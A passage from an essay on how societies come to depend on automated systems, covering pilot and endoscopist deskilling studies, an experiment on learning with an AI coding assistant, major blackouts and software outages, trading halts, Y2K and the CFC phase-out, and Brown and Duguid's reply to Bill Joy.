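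After the first crash, Boeing and the US regulator reminded pilots how to switch off the motor that moves the stabiliser. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did so on 10 March 2019, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian investigators blamed the design. The American board agreed that MCAS was at fault but objected that the Ethiopian report included too little about the crew, who had left the engines at take-off power.

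The 737 MAX crashes are weak evidence of deskilling. The Lion Air pilots lacked information that more manual flying would not have given them, and the Ethiopian pilots had a fallback that was too hard to use when they needed it. The crashes do show that people can lose control of a machine because its maker has not told them how it works. Regulators could still stop the whole fleet, and they grounded the MAX worldwide, for 20 months in the United States, until Boeing made the function compare two sensors and limited how often it could act.

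### What airline pilots forget

Accidents are a poor way to measure skill because investigators seldom know how well the crew could fly years earlier. Stephen Casner and colleagues instead tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots flew routine and unusual flights with different amounts of automation, and the researchers graded their performance and asked what they were thinking about.

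The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the aircraft fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental work of flying without automation, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next or recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more often while the automation was on tended to do worse on these tasks.

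This finding differs somewhat from Bainbridge's account, in which manual skill also declines. It fits Air France 447 well, because the copilots' worst problem was that they did not understand what the aircraft was doing. But the sample was small, and the researchers had no record of how the pilots performed before they started using automation, so the study cannot show how much they had forgotten.

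*Flying the Needles* (2016), by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann, suggests that manual skills also fade when practice is scarce enough. In a simulator, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, followed the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. The study was observational because the airline, not the researchers, assigned pilots to routes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

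### Doctors who look for polyps with AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could turn into cancer, most commonly adenomas. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) investigated how well endoscopists did without this help once they were used to it, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

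Researchers compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres from about three months before and after the AI was introduced. In the later period, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on, and the researchers looked only at examinations without it. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. This drop of six percentage points is large, and it persisted when the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex.

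The study is observational, so something else that changed over those months may have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that the number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and suggested that the extra workload might have caused the drop. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the time of year or the mix of patients may have contributed. The review found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. These are the adenomas most likely to become cancer, but they were too rare for the study to detect a small difference.

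Norwegian researchers did not find the same effect in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, because this count does not require a laboratory test.

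| Share of patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. Neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than before. This trial was not randomised either, since everyone went through the three periods in the same order, and the inexperienced doctors were gaining experience throughout. Three of them also did 25 examinations or fewer in the last period, so the trial could have missed a modest loss of skill.

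The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish drop looks more like reduced attention than lost skill. Doctors with an average of 27 years' experience are unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months, but they could easily get used to waiting for the computer to mark it. In an earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues, people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when AI was helping them.

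Budzyń and two co-authors answered their critics in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, alongside the letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). They wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Programmers who learn with AI

The endoscopists in both studies already knew their job before the AI arrived, but Bainbridge also worried about people who never learn the work. In a randomised software experiment, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, including complete solutions, while the rest had only the instructions and a web search. Everyone then took a quiz without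 AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, though the paper gives the gap as 17 percent. The AI group did not finish significantly faster on average. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need to check a machine's work. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the group without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. The median programmer in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group.

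How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Four programmers who had it write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 percent. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65 percent. But these groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own methods, so those who asked about concepts may have scored higher because they were keener to learn.

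Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years. The experiment lasted only about an hour, and the participants had no reason to remember Trio afterwards. It shows only that people who get help with an unfamiliar task tend to learn less from doing it. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software developer Sean Goedecke questioned whether it proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber", as some readers had concluded.

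The assistant, GPT-4o, was already old when the paper appeared and could only answer questions in a chat window. Newer coding agents do far more of the work, and Shen and Tamkin expected them to reduce learning further. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that such agents make programmers more productive but harm their understanding. Most of the 13 junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that learning through AI was shallower than learning by reading and by trial and error. Some set rules to protect themselves, such as never using a function they did not understand.

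In the first two trial runs of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, between a quarter and a third of the programmers told not to use AI used it anyway. The researchers had to change recruitment platforms and check screen recordings to get a group that worked without it. Employers who want staff to practise without AI may also find that some use it anyway.

### When losing a skill does little harm

People have always given up skills that machines made unnecessary, usually without harm. Few engineers can still use a slide rule, but a broken calculator is easy to replace. Losing a skill is dangerous only if people would need it when the machine failed and could not get another machine or a trained person in time.

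Van de Sande and colleagues prefer the term "skill reallocation". An endoscopist who spends less effort spotting polyps may spend more on making sure the camera has covered every part of the bowel. They regard this as harmless as long as the hospital preserves the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong, and they recommend separately measuring performance with and without AI.

Losing some skill may be worth accepting if the machine prevents more harm than the loss causes. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by about 8 percentage points. If AI raised a clinic's rate from 28 to 36 percent, but the rate without it fell to 22 percent, the clinic's overall rate would still be higher than before unless AI were unavailable for more than 57 percent of examinations (8 ÷ 14 = 0.57).

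The calculation depends on the baseline for the 8-point gain. Budzyń and colleagues warned that doctors in the trials' comparison groups might already have lost some skill. In that case AI would raise the rate only from 22 to 30 percent, and the clinic would be worse off if the AI was unavailable for more than a quarter of examinations. Many observational studies have found no benefit from AI, in which case any loss of skill is a net loss. It is also unclear whether finding more small polyps prevents deaths from cancer, according to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*.

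Averages also don't show what happens when a machine fails everywhere at once. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre contrasted the argument that all that matters is finding more cancers with the worry that an unsupervised AI could make its own mistakes on a massive scale. Switching the AI off would also do more harm if no doctor could manage without it.

The US Naval Academy stopped teaching midshipmen to navigate by the stars after satellite navigation became standard. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable the electronic systems. The academy could do this because some people still knew how to teach it. An organisation that may need a skill again can therefore keep a few experts in practice instead of training everyone.

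### Does practice preserve skills?

Bainbridge recommended that operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise in a simulator if that was impractical. Some operators may welcome manual control. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, because otherwise the operators switched it to manual.

There is good evidence that frequent practice preserves a skill people rarely use. In a randomised trial published in 2019, Anderson and colleagues had health workers practise cardiopulmonary resuscitation at different intervals for a year. At the end, 58 percent of those who practised monthly performed it excellently, compared with 15 percent of those who practised once a year. But resuscitation is a short routine that varies little, so it is easier to rehearse than diagnosing an unfamiliar fault.

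Several letters about the Polish study recommended regular sessions with the AI switched off. But the Polish doctors were already doing nearly half their examinations without AI, and their adenoma detection rate fell in those examinations. If the AI caused the drop, unaided work alone did not prevent it. Doctors may also need to find out what they missed. Bainbridge argued that people develop practical knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on how well it works, and an endoscopist who overlooks a polyp usually gets no feedback.

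Aviation has gone furthest in requiring practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged but did not require airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions allowed. Three years later, the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the agency was poorly placed to tell how often pilots did so. Since 2019, American airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to recover from a full stall and to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings, both of which the Air France crew had failed to do. Simulator tests can show whether pilots learn these skills, but it is much harder to establish whether the training prevents crashes, because such crashes were already very rare.

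Practice works best for failures that somebody has thought of. Bainbridge pointed out that a simulator cannot reproduce an unknown fault, so she wanted operators to practise solving problems as well as following procedures. Before the Lion Air crash, most airlines could not have rehearsed a failure of MCAS, because Boeing had not told them the system existed.

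## Can a society stop or replace a system it depends on?

When a fault that nobody has rehearsed for shuts down a large system, the damage gives a rough idea of how much harm a deliberate shutdown would do. A planned shutdown might do less harm, because people would have time to charge batteries and land aircraft. But it might do more if it lasted longer, since most outages end within days, and a hospital that can run on its generator for two days might not manage two months.

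### The blackout of August 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, and the operators did not notice. Over the next hour and a half, three high-voltage lines shut down after sagging into trees that the company should have cut back. Their current moved to other lines and overloaded them. Another major line shut down shortly after 4 p.m., and within minutes the failure had spread across parts of eight states and Ontario.

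About 50 million people lost power, according to *August 14th Blackout*, the official report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force. Power was out for four days in parts of the United States, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion, or roughly $100 to $250 for each of the approximately 40 million Americans affected.

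According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004), the task force blamed operator error, poor line maintenance and a shortage of reactive power, the part of an alternating current that generators use to raise or lower the voltage. The investigators also calculated that FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed. The blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts, about 41 times as much.

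By the stopping rule described earlier, disconnecting those customers would clearly have been worthwhile. But without alarms, the operators didn't know they were in trouble. Even with alarms, they would have had to black out much of two cities to prevent a disaster that had not happened yet. The task force recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation when they disconnect customers under approved guidelines.

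The causes of the outage were "strikingly similar" to those of earlier outages (report quoted in ACHR News, 2004). The industry already knew how to prevent much of what went wrong, but its rules had been voluntary. The report's most important recommendation was that Congress make reliability standards mandatory, which Congress did in 2005.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power in the first European blackout to result from excessive voltage. A panel of 49 experts investigated and found no single cause, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

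The voltage in Spain had been unsteady all morning. Shortly after noon, power began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this reduced the load on the lines, which raises the voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the slides for its press briefing, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describe what happened next.

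| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 megawatts) |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect (928 megawatts) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

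The plants had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, so each one that disconnected as protection against high voltage raised the voltage for the rest. Klaus Kaschnitz, who co-led the panel, put the point of no return at 12:33:18, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). That was 21 seconds after the transformer near Granada disconnected.

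Spain had shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage, but only about 58 percent of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Staff had manual control of the rest, but the emergency moved too fast for them to switch it on in time. The panel recommended automatic switching.

The automatic defences operated as designed and cut off customers. This helps when a grid has too little power, but when the voltage is too high, it can raise the voltage further by lightening the load on the lines.

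Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the blackout raised doubts about Spain's reliance on renewable energy and its plan to close its nuclear plants, while the government denied that either had exposed the grid to a blackout. The expert findings support a narrower criticism of how voltage was controlled. Spanish rules let renewable plants absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they absorbed less whenever their output fell, regardless of the voltage. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) points out that these plants could have helped to control the voltage if the rules had required it. Spain's grid operator had already noticed this gap in the rules and was waiting for its regulator to approve new ones. Some conventional power stations also did less to control the voltage than they were supposed to.

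The many interacting failures resemble Perrow's system accidents, but the panel thought existing technology could prevent a similar failure. According to ECO News, the panel never learned why certain plants had disconnected, because some plant owners said they had no fault records to hand over.

### How operators restart a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity to start. A gas or coal plant has to run pumps, fans and control computers before it can generate anything, and it normally draws this power from the grid. After a total blackout, operators therefore perform what engineers call a black start, beginning with the few stations that can start by themselves, usually hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with a diesel generator or batteries.

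The first station sends power along a line to a nearby town or to another power station. Operators then add customers and generators in small steps, because supply has to match demand at every moment. Brown (2018), in *Keeping the Lights On*, describes the grid as tightly coupled because of this constraint and because electricity is rarely cheap to store. If operators connect too many customers at once, the generators slow down and shut off, and operators have to start again. After a long outage, refrigerators and heaters all start together, so a neighbourhood may draw more power than it did before the failure.

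Each restarted area is a power island. Before joining two islands, operators have to match their voltage, their frequency and the timing of their alternating current. An island becomes much steadier when it joins a larger grid, so a neighbouring grid that still works is a great help.

After the 2025 blackout, Spain and Portugal restarted their grids with hydroelectric plants and support from neighbouring France and Morocco, according to FAU (2025), a German university. By 3:30 p.m. Spain was running eight islands, which are separately powered sections of the grid, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025). Several other attempts to start islands failed, including some in Galicia and Andalusia, so operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Supply met about half of demand by 10 p.m. By 7 a.m. the next day it met 99.95 percent, according to the Spanish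 grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025).

Britain would have less help from the continent because its cables there carry direct current, which can deliver power but does less to steady the voltage and frequency of an isolated grid, according to *Future-Proofing GB's Power System* by NESO, the British grid operator. By the end of 2026, NESO must be able to restore 60 percent of demand in each region within 24 hours and all of it within five days. So even a country that prepares for a total blackout accepts that some people could be without power for up to five days.

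A restart also depends on communications that can fail along with the grid. The control room has to tell power stations when to start and distributors which districts to connect. If it relies on an ordinary telephone network, it may lose contact when the network's batteries run down. Engineers would then have to drive to substations through streets with no working traffic lights. In Iberia, the national grid operators' own voice systems kept working, but Power Magazine reports that those of some distributors and generators failed, which slowed the restart.

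European guidance (ENTSO-E, 2018) already said that distributors and important power stations must have voice links that work for at least 24 hours without outside electricity. The Iberian restart took less than 24 hours, so links that met this standard should have lasted throughout, unless something other than power failed. The panel's 2026 report again recommended 24 hours of independent communications, and also called for realistic black-start tests and joint training at least every three years.

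Operators also need software to see what they are restarting. Some of the Spanish grid operator's measuring equipment stopped working when the power failed, according to S&P Global. Thousands of rooftop solar systems, which the control rooms could not monitor or control, might switch on automatically as soon as power returned to their street. An isolated section of the grid with only a few generators can collapse if it suddenly has too much power.

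### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Software failures can be just as hard to recover from, even when nothing physical breaks. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike made more than 8 million Windows computers crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The failure affected airlines, banks and health services, among others.

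CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch that had existed since February. One part of the program expected 21 pieces of information, but another part supplied only 20. Tests missed the problem because they accepted any value for the 21st, so the program never had to read it. The July update required a particular value, so the program tried to read the missing item and crashed. Because the program ran in the core of Windows and loaded early, it crashed the whole computer.

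CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. But many computers were crashing before they could receive the correction, so technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the bad file by hand. More than 97 percent of the affected software was back online by 24 July and about 99 percent by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). The company's figures count working copies of its program, which may not match how soon its customers were back to normal.

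The CrowdStrike update caused failures at thousands of otherwise unrelated organisations within an hour and a half, an unusually large common-cause failure. A slower release could have contained it. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to one computer in a hundred and waited an hour, around 80,000 machines might have crashed. The company now releases such updates in stages and lets customers decide when to install them.

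### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Many companies rent computers and databases from Amazon Web Services (AWS) instead of running their own. On the night of 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, one of AWS's main databases, became unreachable in the company's northern Virginia region. Slack and Snapchat were among the services affected, according to ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), and the disruption lasted more than 15 hours.

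AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how the fault arose in a system built for reliability. Computers find the database by looking up its address in a directory. One program writes new versions of the directory entry, and three independent copies of a second program apply them, so that the work can continue if one copy fails. That night one copy was unusually slow. It overwrote the newest entry with an old one just as another copy was deleting old entries, which left the database with no address. Engineers call such an error a race condition, because the result depends on which process finishes first. The maker of FirstEnergy's alarm software also found a race condition behind the software's failure in 2003.

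The engineers found the problem in 50 minutes and restored the address in a little over two and a half hours. But by then many of AWS's servers had lost contact with the system that manages them. They all tried to re-register at once, which overloaded the system so much that their attempts expired before it could finish them. AWS admits it had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this. Its engineers limited incoming requests and restarted some machines, much as grid operators reconnect a few districts at a time.

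A backlog of network changes then caused automatic health checks to treat working equipment as faulty and remove it from service. Engineers recovered the equipment by switching off the automatic removal. Afterwards AWS turned off its directory automation worldwide until it could correct the fault. The company had described this automation as crucial, but it could evidently keep the service running without it for a while.

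In both software failures and both blackouts, recovery took far longer than the failure took to spread.

| Outage | Time to spread | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | Minutes, once the fourth line failed | Up to 4 days, longer in parts of Ontario |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 78 minutes | About 10 days for 99 percent of machines |
| Iberia, 2025 | About 90 seconds | Up to 16 hours |
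| AWS, 2025 | Almost immediate | About 14.5 hours for most services |

### Who had a fallback

The same outage harmed some organisations much more than others. In 2003 Cleveland's main water-pumping stations had no backup generators, so more than a million people lost water pressure as well as electricity. In Iberia hospitals ran on generators, but cash machines and card payments stopped working.

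After the CrowdStrike update, American Airlines was flying almost normally within a couple of days, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at around $500 million. Delta's computers came back, but the system that matches crews to aircraft could not catch up with the changes. Delta needed both working computers and another way to assign crews.

During the AWS outage, customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could use those copies, while customers with data only in Virginia had to wait. But some fallbacks failed in ways their designers had not expected. AWS's own customer support centre switched to another region as planned, then locked out legitimate users because a program was sending it wrong information about their accounts. The centre could bypass that program if it stopped responding, but not if it responded wrongly. Some customers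 elsewhere in the world could not run queries on another database because it checked their identities in Virginia.

These comparisons are not controlled experiments, and an organisation that pays for a fallback may also have better staff or newer equipment. A second copy of everything is expensive, which is partly why customers still disagree about how much redundancy to buy. InfoQ (2025) reports that the outage set off discussions about spreading services across several regions or leaving the public cloud altogether.

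### Trading halts after the flash crash

None of these organisations chose to stop, but stock exchanges do halt trading deliberately. On 6 May 2010, an investment fund's computer program began to sell about $4.1 billion of contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell faster when recent trading volume rose, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which increased the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, then recovered most of the loss within minutes.

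An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. Individual shares had no such protection that afternoon, and some traded for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

Investigators and economists argued for years about how much to blame the fund, the high-speed traders or a London trader who had placed deceptive orders. The halt had worked before anyone knew the answer, which supports the earlier point that stopping a system usually takes less understanding than correcting it.

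American regulators have since extended the idea. Each share may trade only within a band around its recent average price, and if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. A 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 stops the whole market for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time.

A badly designed halt can make a panic worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused stock trading after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day if the fall reached 7 percent. Investors who feared being locked in hurried to sell before the limit. The rule closed the market twice in its first four days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading, and the regulator then suspended the rule.

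Markets are also unusually easy to stop, because investors can nearly always wait five minutes for a price. A ventilator that stopped for five minutes could kill the patient. Trading halts show that people can build a stopping point into a system that runs too fast for them, as long as a machine triggers it and a short stop does little harm.

### The Year 2000 repairs

Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year. Programmers realised that on 1 January 2000 these programs might read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate ages, interest or expiry dates. Nobody could stop all the affected systems, so companies and governments spent years finding and correcting the dates while the systems stayed in use. Estimates of the worldwide cost ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion.

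Very little went wrong when the year 2000 began, and no country lost its electricity supply or banking system. A laboratory in Sheffield gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome screening results because its computer miscalculated their ages. The Pentagon temporarily lost information from some spy satellites, apparently because of a faulty Year 2000 repair.

Sceptics concluded that much of the money had been wasted. Their best evidence came from countries such as Italy and Russia, which prepared late and spent far less but had few serious failures. They argued that most organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke.

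Defenders of the spending replied that these countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that American and other companies had already corrected. Engineers running tests had also found real faults. If a bank had waited, thousands of its programs might have failed on the same night, with every other bank competing for the same programmers.

Both sides are probably right about different systems. A small firm could have waited until January to correct a wrong date on its invoices, but a telephone operator could not safely have waited for faults to appear in its network. The experience of the low-spending countries is good evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but it can't show what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything.

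Programmers had the unusual advantage of knowing the date of the failure in advance, but many of their repairs were still temporary. One cheap method made programs read the years 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and a few programs that still used it failed in January 2020.

### The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, came into use around 1930 as a safe replacement for poisonous refrigerants such as sulphur dioxide. Manufacturers later put them in spray cans and foam, and used them to clean circuit boards. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica in 1985.

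An immediate ban on CFCs would have stopped the production of refrigerators and some asthma inhalers before there were enough substitutes. Governments instead started with the uses that were easiest to replace. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, since a pump or another gas could do the same job. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. As substitutes improved, governments brought the deadlines forward, and industrial countries ended nearly all production by 1996, though inhalers remained exempt for years. Developing countries had until 2010 and received money to help them switch.

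The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, so a manufacturer could not easily escape the limits by moving abroad. This weakened the competitive pressure that had worried Roszak and Moen. Some producers still cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions later fell again.

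Gradual replacement has allowed countries to phase out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances that the Montreal Protocol controls, but the damage will last for decades. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by around 2040 over most of the world and by around 2066 over Antarctica.

### Stopping at once or replacing over years

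People who cannot safely stop a system today may still be able to replace it over several years, as in the earlier example of the water utility. The phase-out of CFCs also needed an authority that could make competitors act together. Gradual replacement does not help against a fault that spreads in 21 seconds, so a society also needs working fallbacks for sudden failures.

One objection is that replacement doesn't end dependence. People rely on refrigeration at least as much now as in 1987. The first widely used substitutes for CFCs still did some damage to ozone. The next generation did not, but many were powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too. Kaczynski could have cited this as evidence that each technical solution creates another technical problem.

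But in the same history, people replaced one part of an essential system several times without losing the use of the system. They still depended on refrigeration, and they kept control over how it worked. In a few cases they eliminated a need entirely. For example, some electronics manufacturers learned to make circuit boards that didn't require cleaning.

The objection is stronger when the substitute shares the old system's weakness. A company that leaves CrowdStrike for a competitor gains little protection if the new program also runs in the core of Windows and updates every machine at once. CrowdStrike says much work remains before security software can do without access to the core. Similarly, a business that moves everything from AWS to another cloud provider still has no fallback if the new provider fails.

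Replacement is also harder when everybody has to use compatible equipment. A factory could change its cleaning fluid on its own, but a computer that uses only a new form of internet address cannot directly reach one that uses only the old form. Engineers published the new form in the 1990s because the old addresses were running out. Some thirty years later, only about half of Google's users connect with the new ones. No authority set a deadline for the whole internet, and companies found ways to share the old addresses.

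A long transition can create faults because the new parts may not do everything the old ones did. Spain was replacing conventional power stations with wind and solar plants, but its rules did not yet require the new plants to take over voltage control. In Britain, NESO requires both conventional and renewable plants to help control voltage. Zero-carbon sources, in which UKERC includes biomass, supplied a record 98.8 percent of British generation for half an hour in April 2026. Operators still keep some power stations, typically gas-fired, running to stabilise the grid. UKERC expects operators to try doing without these stations for short periods first, while they can still turn them back on.

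## Can institutions control the direction of technology?

Countries were able to phase out CFCs because their governments made competing manufacturers give up the chemicals together. John Seely Brown, then chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought Joy had overlooked this kind of collective action. They answered him within weeks in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), and at greater length in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001).

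Brown and Duguid accused Joy of "tunnel vision" because he considered what a technology could do but not how governments, courts, customers and protesters would affect its use. They blamed technological determinism, the belief that technology alone determines society's future, so anyone who understands the machines can predict it. They argued that optimists and pessimists both make this mistake, and that technology and society shape each other. Bob Metcalfe had simply told *Wired* that technology has brakes, but Brown and Duguid tried to identify them.

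According to official figures, the number of self-employed Americans outside farming fell between 1994 and 1999, as the internet was spreading. It was the first fall over a five-year period since 1960. Futurists had long expected computers, and then the internet, to let people leave their offices and work for themselves at home. Millions of office workers started working from home in 2020 because of the pandemic, but most of them kept the same employer.

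### Household nuclear power

In 1940 R. M. Langer, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, predicted that uranium would heat and light every home, and that a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter would power a car. According to Brown and Duguid, experts in 1974 still expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear power stations by the end of the century. It had about 100. Brown and Duguid attribute the shortfall to protesters, worried neighbours, regulators, treaties and rival fuel companies, as well as cost and technical trouble.

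The household reactor is a poor example of society steering a technology, because it was probably never practical. Brown and Duguid themselves quote J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, as writing in 1945 that he did not expect nuclear units to run cars or aeroplanes. The power stations that were never built are better evidence, since engineers knew how to build them. However, utilities also cancelled many orders because construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected.

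A society can also slow a technology down without making itself safer. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on forty years of regulation, gives estimates of about 4,000 eventual cancer deaths from the Chernobyl accident and 13,200 American deaths from coal-fired power station pollution in 2010 alone. Opposition to nuclear power probably increased deaths where utilities burned coal instead of building reactors.

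### Genetically modified crops

Genetically modified crops were Brown and Duguid's most recent example. In the late 1990s the companies that sold them seemed unstoppable. Within a few years European governments had put up legal barriers, Indian protesters had attacked seed companies, and Monsanto had suspended research on sterile seeds. StarLink, a modified maize that American regulators had approved only as animal feed, turned up in human food. Its maker had earned less than $1 million from the licence, and dealing with the contamination was costing hundreds of millions.

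By 2019 farmers in 29 countries were growing genetically modified crops on about 190 million hectares, even though a supporter of food biotechnology had told *The New York Times* in 2001 that it was dead. These crops made up more than nine tenths of American maize, soya and cotton, but European farmers grew hardly any.

This later history supports Brown and Duguid's argument better than the collapse they thought they were seeing. Farmers on both continents could have planted the same seeds, but laws and shoppers led them to make different choices. Europe largely kept modified crops out of its own fields, but it still came to depend on them because its livestock farmers feed their animals large amounts of imported modified soya.

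### New institutions

Institutions are often slow, which Brown and Duguid thought was useful when the danger comes from speed. They also thought that people can invent new institutions when old ones fail. They took the example of the United States around 1900 from the political scientist Robert Putnam. Electricity, cars, telephones and mass migration had disrupted American life, and people responded by passing laws against monopolies and founding hundreds of associations, such as the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People. The wave of reform was real, although some of the organisations on their list are older than they suggest (the American Red Cross dates from 1881).

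Their other example was the atomic age, which produced the Atomic Energy Commission and later the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. This example is less encouraging about how quickly institutions respond. Congress created the first commission in 1946 and gave it the job of promoting nuclear power, and later of regulating it too. Congress separated the two jobs only in 1974, and the accident at Three Mile Island five years later showed that the new regulator still had much to learn. The United States still has no permanent store for its most radioactive waste.

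Brown and Duguid hoped that Joy's warning would help prevent what he feared. Their precedent was the economist Thomas Malthus, who warned around 1800 that population doubles every 25 years while food production grows only by a fixed amount. At those rates, over two centuries population would have grown 256-fold and food production ninefold. Population actually grew about sixfold, and food production kept up. In their first reply, Brown and Duguid said that Malthus had helped to prevent the famine he predicted. In the second, they said that his prediction failed because farming improved and families became smaller, changes that owed little to his warning. They added that his argument had served to justify harsh treatment of the poor. The warning about CFCs would have been a better precedent, because governments acted on it.

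### A footnote about computer networks

Joy mainly feared things that copy themselves. Brown and Duguid replied that nothing can copy itself without a suitable environment, which people can change, as they did when they built sewers to stop the spread of disease. They said the same of computer viruses, because a network spreads the cure as quickly as the virus and users can, as a last resort, disconnect or shut down their computers.

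In note 24 they conceded that economically advanced societies had become "remarkably dependent" on computer networks despite the networks' "evident fragility". But they answered that "threats to computer networks are not threats to the existence of humanity", and Joy's essay was about the latter.

This is a fair reply to Joy's fear of extinction, but it doesn't answer the argument about dependence, because a long network failure could kill a great many people without endangering the species. The concession also weakens their last resort. An office in 2000 could work on paper for a day with its computers unplugged, but a hospital or an airline that unplugged its computers today would face much of the disruption that the CrowdStrike update caused.

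### What they got wrong about robots

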